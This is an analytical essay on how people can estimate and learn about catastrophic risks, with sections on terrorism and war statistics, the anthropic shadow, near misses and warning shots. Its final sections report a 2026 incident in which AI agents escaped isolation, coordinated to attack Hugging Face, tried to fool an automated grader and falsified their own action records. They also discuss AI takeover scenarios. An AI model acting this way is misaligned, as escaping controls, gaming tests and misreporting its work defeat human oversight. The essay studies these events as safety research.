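The theorems also assume that abstaining is risk-free and always yields zero, which may not be true in practice. A government that blocks a technology still faces whatever attackers can already do, and it may be blocking a defense. Suppose the yearly chance of a final pandemic is 0.5 percent, and a new way of making vaccines would cut it to 0.2 percent but add a 0.1 percent chance of misuse. The total risk with the technology would be about 0.3 percent, so refusing it would be more dangerous. Anyone who uses the theorems to argue for a ban therefore has to show that doing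 nothing is safer.

The mentor is harder to identify. Cohen and colleagues write that people must be able to trust a mentor not to cause the disaster they fear, so a pilot should teach flying and a surgeon should teach surgery. Pilots and surgeons know what is safe largely because others made fatal mistakes before them. One country can likewise learn from a disaster that ruined another, but humanity as a whole has no older civilization to learn from.

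Scientists could serve as mentors where a new danger is similar enough to ones they have studied. But small changes sometimes have large effects. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who modified the mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive for mice. The modified virus killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Experience with ordinary mousepox would have been a bad guide to its effects. Plaut and colleagues respond to this kind of objection by saying that a good description of the situation would distinguish two such cases, however alike they look. That is true, but a biologist would already have to know which changes are dangerous to write such a description.

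Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be any policy that people know to be safe, so it could also be established practice. A laboratory would then do only what others had done without disaster, and ask before doing anything new. Cohen and Hutter warn that experts may fail to recognize a dangerous sequence of actions even if they would never carry it out themselves. A reviewer who approves or rejects proposals may therefore give less protection than a rule of copying what has worked. But a practice that was safe against last year's attackers may not be safe against this year's, and the laboratory could not tell from its own record.

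Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application where no safe mentor exists. A hospital can follow this advice by not buying a surgical robot. A government can follow it for technologies it controls, but not for those an attacker or another state already has.

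## What past attacks reveal about the largest possible one

If a single error can be final, people need to know how bad an attack could be before anyone carries it out. The deadliest past attack shows only that the worst possible one is at least as bad, so statisticians have tried to learn more by fitting a curve to past attacks of all sizes and extending it beyond the largest.

### Heavy tails and the power law

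Death tolls from attacks have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that most deadly attacks kill only a few people, but a small number kill hundreds and account for much of the total harm. Adult heights, by contrast, cluster around an average, and no adult is ten times as tall as another.

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, illustrate a heavy tail by imagining that heights in the United States had one, with roughly the same average as now. About 60,000 Americans would be as tall as the tallest man on record (2.72 meters), one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be only 17 centimeters tall.

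Deaths in terrorist attacks approximately follow a power law, which is a particularly simple heavy-tailed distribution. The chance that an attack kills at least x people is

P(at least x deaths) = (m / x)^(α − 1),

where m is the size at which the pattern begins and α is called the exponent. For terrorism α is about 2.4, so attacks at least ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare (10^1.4 ≈ 25). Out of 1,000 attacks that each kill at least 10 people, about 40 should kill at least 100, and one or two should kill at least 1,000. Those 40 attacks would cause about 40 percent of the deaths.

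A power law sets no upper limit on the size of an attack. It gives a tiny but positive probability to one that kills 83 billion people, ten times as many as are alive. It can therefore fit the recorded attacks very well and still be wrong about the largest possible one. That limit has to come from another source, such as the physics of the weapon.

### How surprising was September 11?

In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the September 11 attacks were a freak event or one that the rest of the record should lead people to expect. They used a database of 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide from 1968 to 2007. The database lists attacks in different places separately, so its largest entry is the attack in New York, which killed 2,749 people. The second largest is the coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar,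 Iraq, which killed about 500 people in 2007.

They first removed the New York attack from the data. They then drew attacks at random from the rest, with repeats allowed, to make a new record of the same length. They fitted a curve to the larger attacks in this new record and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. They did this 10,000 times and averaged the results. The repetition matters because the fit depends heavily on a few large attacks, and those attacks could easily have been slightly different.

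A rough version of the calculation uses an exponent of 2.4, which gives an attack that kills at least 10 people a chance of (10/2,749)^1.4, or about 1 in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749. The database has roughly 1,000 attacks with at least 10 deaths, so the chance that at least one of them would kill that many is 1 − (1 − 1/2,600)^1,000, or about 32 percent. The full method gave 30 percent with a power law that starts at 10 deaths, and different results with other curves.

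| Curve fitted to the larger attacks | Chance of at least one attack this large, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law, starting point chosen by the computer | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The stretched exponential and the log-normal eventually fall faster than any power law, but tests on the recorded attacks could not show which of the three curves was right. Clauset and Woodard therefore gave a range of 11 to 35 percent and concluded that September 11 was not an outlier. They got a similar answer using only data up to 1998, so someone could have made the estimate before the attack.

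This helps correct the idea that September 11 was unimaginable, but it is much less useful for finding the largest possible attack, because the curves diverge more as attacks get larger. At 2,749 deaths, an attack is three times as likely under the power law as under the log-normal. The database had no larger attacks to show which curve fits better beyond that size.

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as September 11 from 2012 to 2021. They estimated it at 19 to 46 percent if the world had about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, and 4 to 12 percent if it had 400. The number of attacks therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of curve.

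No attack in that decade killed as many people. The Islamic State's massacre of Iraqi cadets near Tikrit in June 2014 killed up to 1,700, and Hamas's attack on Israel in October 2023 killed about 1,200 in many places. The forecast gave such an attack at most about an even chance, so one decade without one is weak evidence against the forecast. The two later massacres also make September 11 look less isolated, since their death tolls fall in the wide gap between those of Sinjar and New York.

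Other researchers have found the same pattern in newer data. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) reports it for attacks on individual cities between 2002 and 2014. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* (2026) fits power laws to deaths per event in those two wars, but it considers no other curve, so it cannot show whether another would fit better. Neither study updates the estimate of 11 to 35 percent.

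### Objections to the estimate

Among about 1,000 attacks that follow the fitted power law, there is a 5 percent chance that the largest kills more than 12,000 people and a 1 percent chance that it kills more than 37,000. In *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, Mohler (2013) asks whether an attack with knives or guns could kill that many. If not, those weapons have a damage ceiling that the fitted curve does not include.

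The estimate also changes when the curve has to fit the largest attacks closely. For attacks with explosives, Clauset and Woodard had estimated a 37 percent chance of one as large as September 11. Mohler fitted a separate curve to the 43 deadliest bombings and got about 4 percent, but acknowledges that 43 attacks may be too few for a reliable fit.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated attacks for which they knew the right answer. In two of their six tests, the 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 64 and 71 percent of the time, so the intervals in the table may be too narrow.

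Gill (2013) doubts that forty years of terrorism come from one stable process. Homegrown terrorism declined sharply in Western Europe during that time but grew in India and parts of the former Soviet bloc. The data also leave out attacks that terrorists canceled or police stopped. Clauset and Woodard had acknowledged a related limit, which is that their estimate assumes prevention continues as it did in the past. If governments stopped trying to prevent attacks, the old record would be a poor guide to future ones.

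Clauset and Woodard's *Rejoinder* (2013) defends the power law as the only one of these curves that had a published explanation. It also warns that more flexible curves may fit chance features of a few large attacks. This is a reasonable defense of a simple model, but Clauset and Woodard concede that statisticians have no clear way to choose between models that disagree about rare events.

More data would help only very slowly. If terrorism follows the power law with no upper limit, 1,000 attacks that each kill at least 10 people have only a 6 percent chance of including one that kills more than 10,000. A record of that size would therefore probably look the same even if no attack could kill more than 10,000 people. Researchers would need about 47,500 such attacks to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one above 10,000 deaths. At the average rate from 1968 to 2007, that would take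 about 1,900 years.

### Wars and a ceiling that nobody has reached

Death tolls from wars have even heavier tails than those from terrorism. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) finds exponents of 1.54 to 1.64 in three databases of wars and armed conflicts. With an exponent of 1.6, wars that kill at least ten times as many people are only about four times as rare.

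This difference determines whether the average death toll is finite. Suppose wars are sorted into classes, each with ten times the deaths per war of the class before it. Each class has a quarter as many wars as the one before, so it has about 2.5 times as many deaths in total. If the classes went on forever, total deaths would keep growing and the average would be infinite. For terrorism, each class has only 1/25 as many attacks as the one before, and so about 40 percent as many deaths, which keeps both the total and the average finite.

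*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) found this apparently infinite average in data on 565 armed conflicts between AD 1 and 2015, each with more than 3,000 deaths. Many of the death tolls are rough guesses. Historians often say that the An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million people, but the true number could be a tenth of that. Cirillo and Taleb randomly removed, repeated and altered conflicts, and the average still looked infinite in more than 99 percent of the resulting data sets.

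As with epidemics, the average only looks infinite, because the world population limits the harm. Cirillo and Taleb set this ceiling, H, at the 7.2 billion people alive in 2015 and used a formula that stretches the scale near it. If y is the number of deaths in a war, then, ignoring a small correction for the minimum size, the stretched number is

z = −H × ln(1 − y/H).

For a war that kills 1 percent of humanity, or 72 million people, z is 72.4 million, so the stretching barely changes the number. For one that kills half of humanity, or 3.6 billion people, z is about 5 billion. As y approaches the whole population, z grows without limit, so standard methods for heavy tails work on it. Cirillo and Taleb fitted a curve to the stretched numbers, converted it back into deaths and calculated the average, which they call the shadow mean.

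The shadow mean, which estimates the true average death toll, was at least 1.5 times the simple average of the recorded conflicts. The main calculation adjusted every death toll to the 2015 population and included only conflicts with at least 145,000 deaths on that scale. The recorded average was 17.7 million deaths and the shadow mean was 36.9 million, about twice as high. The recorded average is too low because much of the true average comes from wars so rare that none has happened yet.

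In a companion paper, *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, Taleb and Cirillo (2015) explain why we cannot tell a very distant ceiling from no ceiling by looking only at past wars. A curve that stops at the ceiling, H, and one that goes on forever are almost identical until they get close to H. No conflict in their data killed more than about 19 percent of the world's people, so the recorded wars fit both curves about equally well.

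The ceiling in their calculation, H, therefore came from a census, not from the record of wars. Raising H to 9 billion increases the shadow mean by less than 10 percent, to 40.4 million. The mean is thus fairly reliable if the ceiling is anywhere near the world population, but we can learn very little from it about where the ceiling is. If all existing weapons together could kill at most 5 billion people, the recorded wars would look much the same.

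The size of the correction is also open to dispute. In *Moments of undersampled distributions*, Corral (2024) considers the stretching formula arbitrary in Cirillo and Taleb's later application of the method to epidemics. The formula implies that epidemics that kill almost everyone are more likely than ones that kill somewhat fewer people, which Corral sees no reason to believe. In a simplified version of the method, about 1 in 700 large epidemics kills everybody, and these epidemics account for more than a third of the average death toll.

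Corral tried other formulas that give similar results for small and medium epidemics but different results near the ceiling. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the average death toll ranged from 2.7 million to 29.9 million, depending on the formula. Cirillo and Taleb's formula gave 26.5 million, and the average for recorded epidemics was 14 million. Cutting the power law off at the world population gave 18.3 million. There are too few recorded epidemics to tell which formula is right.

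Corral's criticism weakens the claim that the true average must be well above the recorded one, since some of these formulas put it below. But it adds support to the point about ceilings, because even among researchers who agree that no disaster can kill more than 8 billion people, estimates of the average can differ elevenfold, since it depends on events nobody has seen.

### New weapons and adapting attackers

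Extending a curve makes sense only if future attacks come from the same process as past ones. Clauset and Woodard found that the power law held over four decades, through the end of the Cold War and the rise of suicide bombing. But they thought the process was unlikely to stay stable in the long run, because technology, population and politics all change.

Before August 1945, no single bomb had killed 10,000 people. No one could have learned from a list of earlier bombings, however long, what one bomb could do to Hiroshima.

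According to Clauset and Woodard, attacks with chemical or biological weapons can be very large but have been rare at every size. We therefore have the least data on the weapons that could do the most harm. Thousands of bombings and shootings give a precise estimate of how often bomb and gun attacks of each size occur, but almost no information about what an engineered germ could do.

One proposed explanation of the power law suggests that it might not hold for attacks with a contagious germ. *Patterns in Conflict Dynamics in Yemen and Syria* relies on a model in which fighters keep joining into groups and the groups keep breaking up. If larger groups kill more people, this process produces a power law in deaths. The model therefore ties the harm from an attack to the size of the group behind it. With a contagious germ, the harm would not depend on group size, because one person could release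 it and the victims would spread it.

The record of past attacks may understate the current risk because attackers look for methods that defenders have overlooked. But defenders adapt too. Locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back have made a repeat of September 11 harder, so data that still include the 2,749 deaths may overstate the risk.

Even simple counts of rare human acts can mislead. White (2013) gives the example of assassinations of American presidents. Someone in 1864 who relied on history would have predicted none over the next forty years, because none had yet occurred, but three presidents were killed by 1901. Someone in 1902 who relied on the previous forty years would have predicted about five in the twentieth century, but there was only one.

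A long quiet period also does not show that the danger has passed. Cirillo and Taleb calculated that wars with at least 5 million deaths began about 93 years apart on average, at very irregular intervals. Sixty or seventy years without one is therefore normal, even if the risk has not changed.

### The anthropic shadow

The historical record also can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to observe it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this makes people underestimate the chance of disasters that might kill everyone. Observers exist only where no earlier disaster killed them or their ancestors, so the histories they see are unusually lucky. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories that nobody could have survived to observe.

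"Anthropic Shadow" uses the example of an enormous volcanic eruption, like the one at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50 percent chance of happening in a given million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Among 2,000 planets like Earth, the eruption would happen on 1,000, and people would survive on 100 of those. With the 1,000 planets that had no eruption, 1,100 would still be inhabited. Only 100 of those 1,100, or 1 in 11, would have had an eruption.

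If the survivors used this frequency as their estimate, they would put the risk at about 9 percent when it was really 50 percent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have "no confidence" in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone.

One way to avoid this problem is to use evidence that the disaster would not have erased. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005) considers cosmic events that could destroy whole regions of space. If such events were common, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early. Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests these events are rare.

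Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed. The survivors on those planets know the number of eruptions, but they also know that life has lasted a long time, which would be very unlikely if deadly eruptions were common. The factor of 5.5 leaves out this second piece of evidence.

An invented example shows how the two pieces of evidence fit together. Suppose a record covers 22 periods and contains two eruptions, a frequency of 1 in 11. Suppose also that the true chance of an eruption in each period is either 1 in 2 or 1 in 11, and that life has a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption.

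If the chance of an eruption in each period is 1 in 2, life survives all 22 periods only about once in 500,000 tries. If it is 1 in 11, life survives about 15 percent of the time. The fact that life survived thus favors the lower rate by almost 80,000 to 1. Among worlds where life survives, those with the higher rate are about 15 times as likely to have had exactly two eruptions, which is the effect Ćirković and colleagues point to. Survival and the two eruptions together still favor the lower rate by about 5,000 to 1. Getting two heads in 22 coin tosses would favor a coin that lands heads 1 time in 11 over a fair coin by exactly the same odds.

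Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth from a safe distance. Jill would have been alive to notice if an eruption had killed everyone on Earth. She can therefore treat Earth's long survival and its record of eruptions as ordinary evidence, and she concludes that the true rate of eruptions is close to the observed one. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. Thomas argues that Jack should reach the same conclusion, because he learns nothing more about volcanoes from being Jack rather than Jill.

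This is a strong reply to the claim that the record needs a correction of 5.5, but, as Thomas acknowledges, it rests on a contested view of how people should reason from the fact that they exist. Some philosophers would treat Jack and Jill differently. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also concludes that the simple estimate is probably fine, though it acknowledges a high chance of having missed something.

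The dispute matters most for natural risks, which have a long record and were the main subject of Ćirković and colleagues' paper. Thomas discusses an estimate based on humanity's age of about 200,000 years. A species with a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year would have less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. If Thomas is right, humanity's survival is excellent evidence that the natural risk is lower than 1 in 14,000 per year.

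Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for only 81 years. If the anthropic shadow is real, surviving those years is no evidence about weapons that would certainly kill everyone. If Thomas is right, it is weak evidence, because humanity would have had a 44 percent chance of lasting 81 years even with a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. We have no survival record for weapons that nobody has built yet.

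## Learning before the worst attack: near misses, warning shots and calculation

The main reply to Bostrom's argument is that people can learn about a final disaster without suffering one. They can study smaller events that resemble it, copy organizations that rarely fail, or work out from theory what would happen. Unlike the learners in the formal models, they have no mentor, because nobody has faced such a danger.

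### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have become a disaster but did not. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. In 1976 NASA began collecting confidential reports of such events from pilots at every airline, and the Federal Aviation Administration agreed not to punish pilots for most honest mistakes they reported. NASA has since received more than two million reports.

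James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz explain in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (1991) how an organization can learn from very few disasters, or none. It can study a single event in great detail and treat what almost happened as if it had happened. They regard each real event as one draw from many that were possible, so an investigator who looks only at the outcome throws away most of the information. But they note that when a pilot swerves and avoids a collision, the event is evidence both that planes come too close and that pilots can cope, so an organization may choose whichever lesson it prefers.

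A near miss can be strong evidence that safety is poor, even though it caused no harm. Suppose a laboratory has an inner and an outer seal, and a near miss means that the inner seal fails but the outer one holds. In a badly run laboratory, the inner seal fails in 10 percent of experiments, and the outer seal then holds half the time. In a well-run one, the inner seal fails in 0.1 percent of experiments, and the outer seal then holds 99 percent of the time. Near misses happen in 5 percent of experiments in the bad laboratory and about 0.1 percent in the good one, so they are about 50 times as likely in the bad laboratory. A manager who records only that no germ escaped will draw the opposite conclusion, because that result is slightly more likely in the good laboratory.

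Many people judge near misses the way this manager does. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked students and NASA staff to judge the manager of an imaginary spacecraft mission. The manager's decisions were the same in every version, but participants rated the manager about as highly when luck saved the mission as when nothing went wrong, and lower when the mission failed. In another experiment, participants chose whether to drive a simulated Mars rover through weather that might wreck it. Those who knew the rover had survived such weather before were more willing to drive, even though everyone had the same figures for the chance of damage. NASA's weak response to the foam that hit a booster on Atlantis fits this pattern.

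Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found in 2012 that people took more precautions when they thought of a near miss as a disaster that had almost happened than when they thought of it as one that had not happened. The participants mostly made choices on paper, with little at stake, but the results suggest that an organization can learn more from a near miss by recording how close it came to disaster.

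In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan describes near misses he found in the history of American nuclear forces. On October 28, 1962, at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile heading from Cuba to Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the test for a real attack. In November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the live screens of American warning centers, and fighters took off before officers could establish that it was false. The Air Force then built a separate facility for testing its warning software, 17 years after the false alarm in New Jersey.

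Sagan thinks nuclear organizations learned slowly because people who reported mistakes risked punishment, secrecy kept lessons from spreading, and commanders took close calls as proof that the safeguards worked. Governments sometimes learned faster. In 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

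Even a complete list of near misses leaves out a number that people need:

yearly chance of disaster ≈ near misses per year × chance that a near miss becomes a disaster.

If a serious false alarm happens every five years and has a 1 in 200 chance of starting a nuclear war, the yearly risk is about 0.1 percent. If the chance is 1 in 10, the yearly risk is 2 percent. Records can show how often serious false alarms happen, but none has ever started a nuclear war, so there are no cases from which to estimate the chance that one will. For a weapon that nobody has built yet, there are no near misses to count either.

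### Organizations that cannot afford a first failure

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, studied organizations that do dangerous work with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and the Navy's aircraft carriers. La Porte and Paula Consolini wrote in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory* (1991) that a major failure in these organizations would do more harm than any lesson from it could justify. They can experiment with small things, but they cannot use trial and error to learn what causes a major accident.

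Instead, they look for small errors and correct them early. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when planes are landing in quick succession, whoever knows the job best makes the decisions, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. When an air traffic controller gets busy, colleagues gather to watch for conflicts that the controller may have missed. On the carrier Carl Vinson, a sailor once reported losing a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The officers diverted planes already in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and they publicly commended the sailor the next day.

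These organizations once had poor safety records. The Navy and Marine Corps lost 776 aircraft in 1954 alone, and a fire on the carrier Forrestal killed 134 people in 1967. Sailors learned many of today's precautions from such losses, which were terrible but bounded. The carriers are therefore good evidence that people can prevent familiar kinds of accidents, but much weaker evidence that they can prevent a kind nobody has seen.

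Sagan also found that added safeguards can create new dangers. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases too. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm incorrectly, so it gave the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

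### Calculating a disaster before it can happen

Physicists assessed one possible final disaster by calculation, without a trial. In 1942 Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might make nitrogen in the air fuse, releasing heat that would fuse more nitrogen until the whole atmosphere burned. Hans Bethe soon concluded that it would not. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, a year after the first test.

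The fire could spread only if fusion released energy faster than the hot gas lost it as radiation. The three physicists did not know exactly how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they assumed a rate close to the highest that seemed physically possible. Even then, the gas lost energy faster than fusion released it at every temperature they considered. The argument is powerful because it covers every bomb that could heat the air, whatever its owner intends. But the report ends by recommending more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

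A correct calculation protects people only if they can tell that it is correct. Scientists from the same laboratory later miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). If an argument shows that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the true risk may come mostly from the chance that the argument is wrong:

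P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but 1 in 1,000 such reports contains a serious flaw, and the chance of disaster in those cases is 1 in 100. The possibility of a flaw then contributes a risk of 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the figure in the report. Checking the arithmetic again might not find the flaw, because it could be in the theory or in the simplified model used to apply it.

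A second argument helps more if it would fail for different reasons. With the same invented figures, two fully independent arguments would both be flawed in one case in a million, and the total risk would fall to about 1 in 100 million. But if one in ten flaws in the first argument also invalidated the second, the total risk would be about 1 in a million.

Ord and colleagues applied their method to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva that some people feared might create a black hole able to swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays hit the Earth with more energy without destroying it. Critics pointed out that black holes made by cosmic rays would fly straight through the planet, while some made by the collider might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano then showed that dense stars would stop the black holes made by cosmic rays, yet these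 stars have lasted for a very long time. This evidence also avoids the anthropic shadow, because people on Earth could have noticed if such stars kept vanishing.

Biologists have no equations for a new germ as reliable as those for hot nitrogen, but they can still learn from theory. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in Science that mirror bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants, and recommended that nobody create them. Some of the scientists had been working toward mirror life themselves, and they changed their minds at least a decade before anyone was likely to succeed. That is about the best result that learning without an attack or accident can have. But researchers are much easier to persuade than an attacker who wants the germ because it is dangerous.

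### What a warning shot needs

A warning shot is a limited incident that reveals a much larger danger early enough for people to act. It helps only if it comes from the same mechanism as the disaster and people recognize what it means and act on it.

Damage to the ozone layer met all four conditions. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated in 1974 that common industrial chemicals would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Several countries banned the chemicals in spray cans, but other uses continued. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to cut production of the main chemicals by about half, and in 1990 they agreed to phase them out. The earlier calculation helped people understand the hole quickly.

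If useful warnings occur at a steady rate of w per year and final disasters at a rate of d, the chance that a useful warning comes first is w/(w + d). Suppose a limited incident happens every five years on average and a final disaster every 50 years. The chance that an incident comes first is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.02), or 91 percent. But if only one incident in four leads to effective action, w falls to 0.05 and the chance that effective action comes first is 71 percent. Governments can raise that figure by preparing to respond, even if they cannot affect how often incidents happen. The warning must also come before the point of no return. On the Institute for Security and Technology's severity scale, measurable harm may not come before that point.

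### The dispute over AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In *Will there be warning shots?* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025), they doubt that the world will get a clear warning, or that it would use one well. They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop. Any smaller disaster would probably come from a weaker system, and people could blame something else. If a terrorist made a bioweapon with an AI's help, for example, companies might say they needed smarter AI to defend against pandemics.

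Yudkowsky and Soares also expect people to get used to the warning signs before the signs become alarming. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence may occasionally try to escape in a laboratory test, but it won't do a tenth of the damage a superintelligence could. By the time a later model tries harder to escape, such attempts will no longer seem surprising.

Yudkowsky and Soares also object that AI companies cannot diagnose failures as NASA did. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, NASA engineers traced the probable causes to particular wires, a leaking coolant line and the pure oxygen in the cabin. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that because AI companies train their systems rather than assemble them from parts they understand, the companies cannot find the equivalent of the faulty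 wire and instead just retrain a model until the bad behavior becomes rare.

Yudkowsky and Soares use COVID to show how governments can waste a warning. Before the pandemic, some experts worried about accidents in laboratories that made viruses more contagious or deadly in order to study them. Scientists still disagree about whether such an accident started the pandemic. Yudkowsky and Soares think even a small chance that it did should have ended the riskiest work, but in August 2025 that work was continuing with few restrictions worldwide. They acknowledge that the United States was moving to stop paying for it. A presidential order in May 2025 had paused federal funding.

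The US government had acted faster in an earlier case. In October 2014 it paused funding for some of the same research after accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, although nobody had died. The accidents were much smaller than the pandemic, but their cause was clear and the pandemic's is disputed, which suggests that recognizing the cause can matter more than the size of the event. Such a response can also lapse quickly, as it did when the government lifted the pause in 2017.

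Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue that hoping for a warning shot is both callous and mistaken. They imagine an AI that controls intensive care machines and kills several thousand patients. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty update, and lawyers offer explanations that protect their clients. By the time investigators find the cause, most people have lost interest. These campaigners think an incident changes minds only if people already know what it would mean, can recognize it quickly and see what to do next. They conclude that advocates have to persuade people beforehand.

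Warnings may also be more common than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. Companies replace their models often, so an AI that expected to be replaced might act before it was ready. An AI's abilities are also uneven, and one that is excellent at hacking may be poor at judging whether anyone will notice. Both factors make a failed attempt more likely, but they don't improve how people would respond to it.

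Another argument, from August 2026, is that governments may not need a disaster before they act on AI. They often wait for one when the victims will be other people, but an AI catastrophe could kill politicians too. Governments recognized the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, so they might treat AI as seriously as a possible war once they understood the danger.

The history supports only part of this argument. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls showed British officials that a small amount of uranium could make an enormously powerful bomb. Britain and the United States took the calculation seriously, but they responded by racing to build the bomb because they feared that Germany would get it first. The first American plan for international control came in 1946, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and failed. Governments that regard AI as a source of military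 power could also race to build it.

### The Hugging Face break-in

An incident in July 2026 can help test these claims. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents could break into software. It meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet, but they got out and attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the agents' behavior with OpenAI's permission.

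Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents mainly wanted to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test so they could fool it. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Some also worked on ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records the investigators assessed contained small falsifications.

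OpenAI had missed several earlier signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May. In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff repaired the service and the tests resumed. The repair happened to erase the messages, and the leaders handling the crash did not know what the agents had been doing. By July 8 the agents were communicating again. OpenAI had treated a near miss as an outage, much as participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments treated lucky outcomes as successes.

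OpenAI did not learn that its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It was not running its automatic monitors on the tests involved. When OpenAI later ran its current monitors on the records, it found that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

OpenAI soon called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. It is less clear whether the incident came from the same mechanism that could cause a catastrophe. The agents evaded their controls, cooperated and deceived, all of which an AI would need to do to take power from people. But they were trying to pass a test, the attack didn't improve their scores, and some of them refused to take part.

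Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gives a more alarming personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Compared with the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, the incident felt to her more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She thinks that within another six months agents might be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they might later draw more capable models into it. "Halfway" is an impression, since nobody can measure this distance. She has firmer grounds for doubting that another warning will be as clear, because these agents falsified records to fool a scoring program, and agents that put the same effort into fooling human investigators would be harder to catch.

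The investigation is also relevant to the claim that nobody can diagnose an AI's failures. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. It also found that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. Engineers can respond to these findings by removing impossible tasks and rewarding agents for stopping. The findings do not identify what inside the model produced the behavior, so they are less complete than NASA's explanation of the Apollo fire, but they let engineers do more than the blind retraining that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

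The outside inquiry was limited. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, studied mostly one week of activity, and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long records. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. They still praised OpenAI for inviting them back twice and sharing more data. Readers commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, an online copy of the report, objected that investigators who depend on a company's goodwill are not independent, and one asked for access like that of air-crash investigators. METR itself had asked companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers look for the causes of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

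In its first round of repairs, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, tightened the isolation of its agents and extended its monitoring. On September 20 another agent still reached the internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. Kahn, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026), concluded that the earlier measures had been insufficient.

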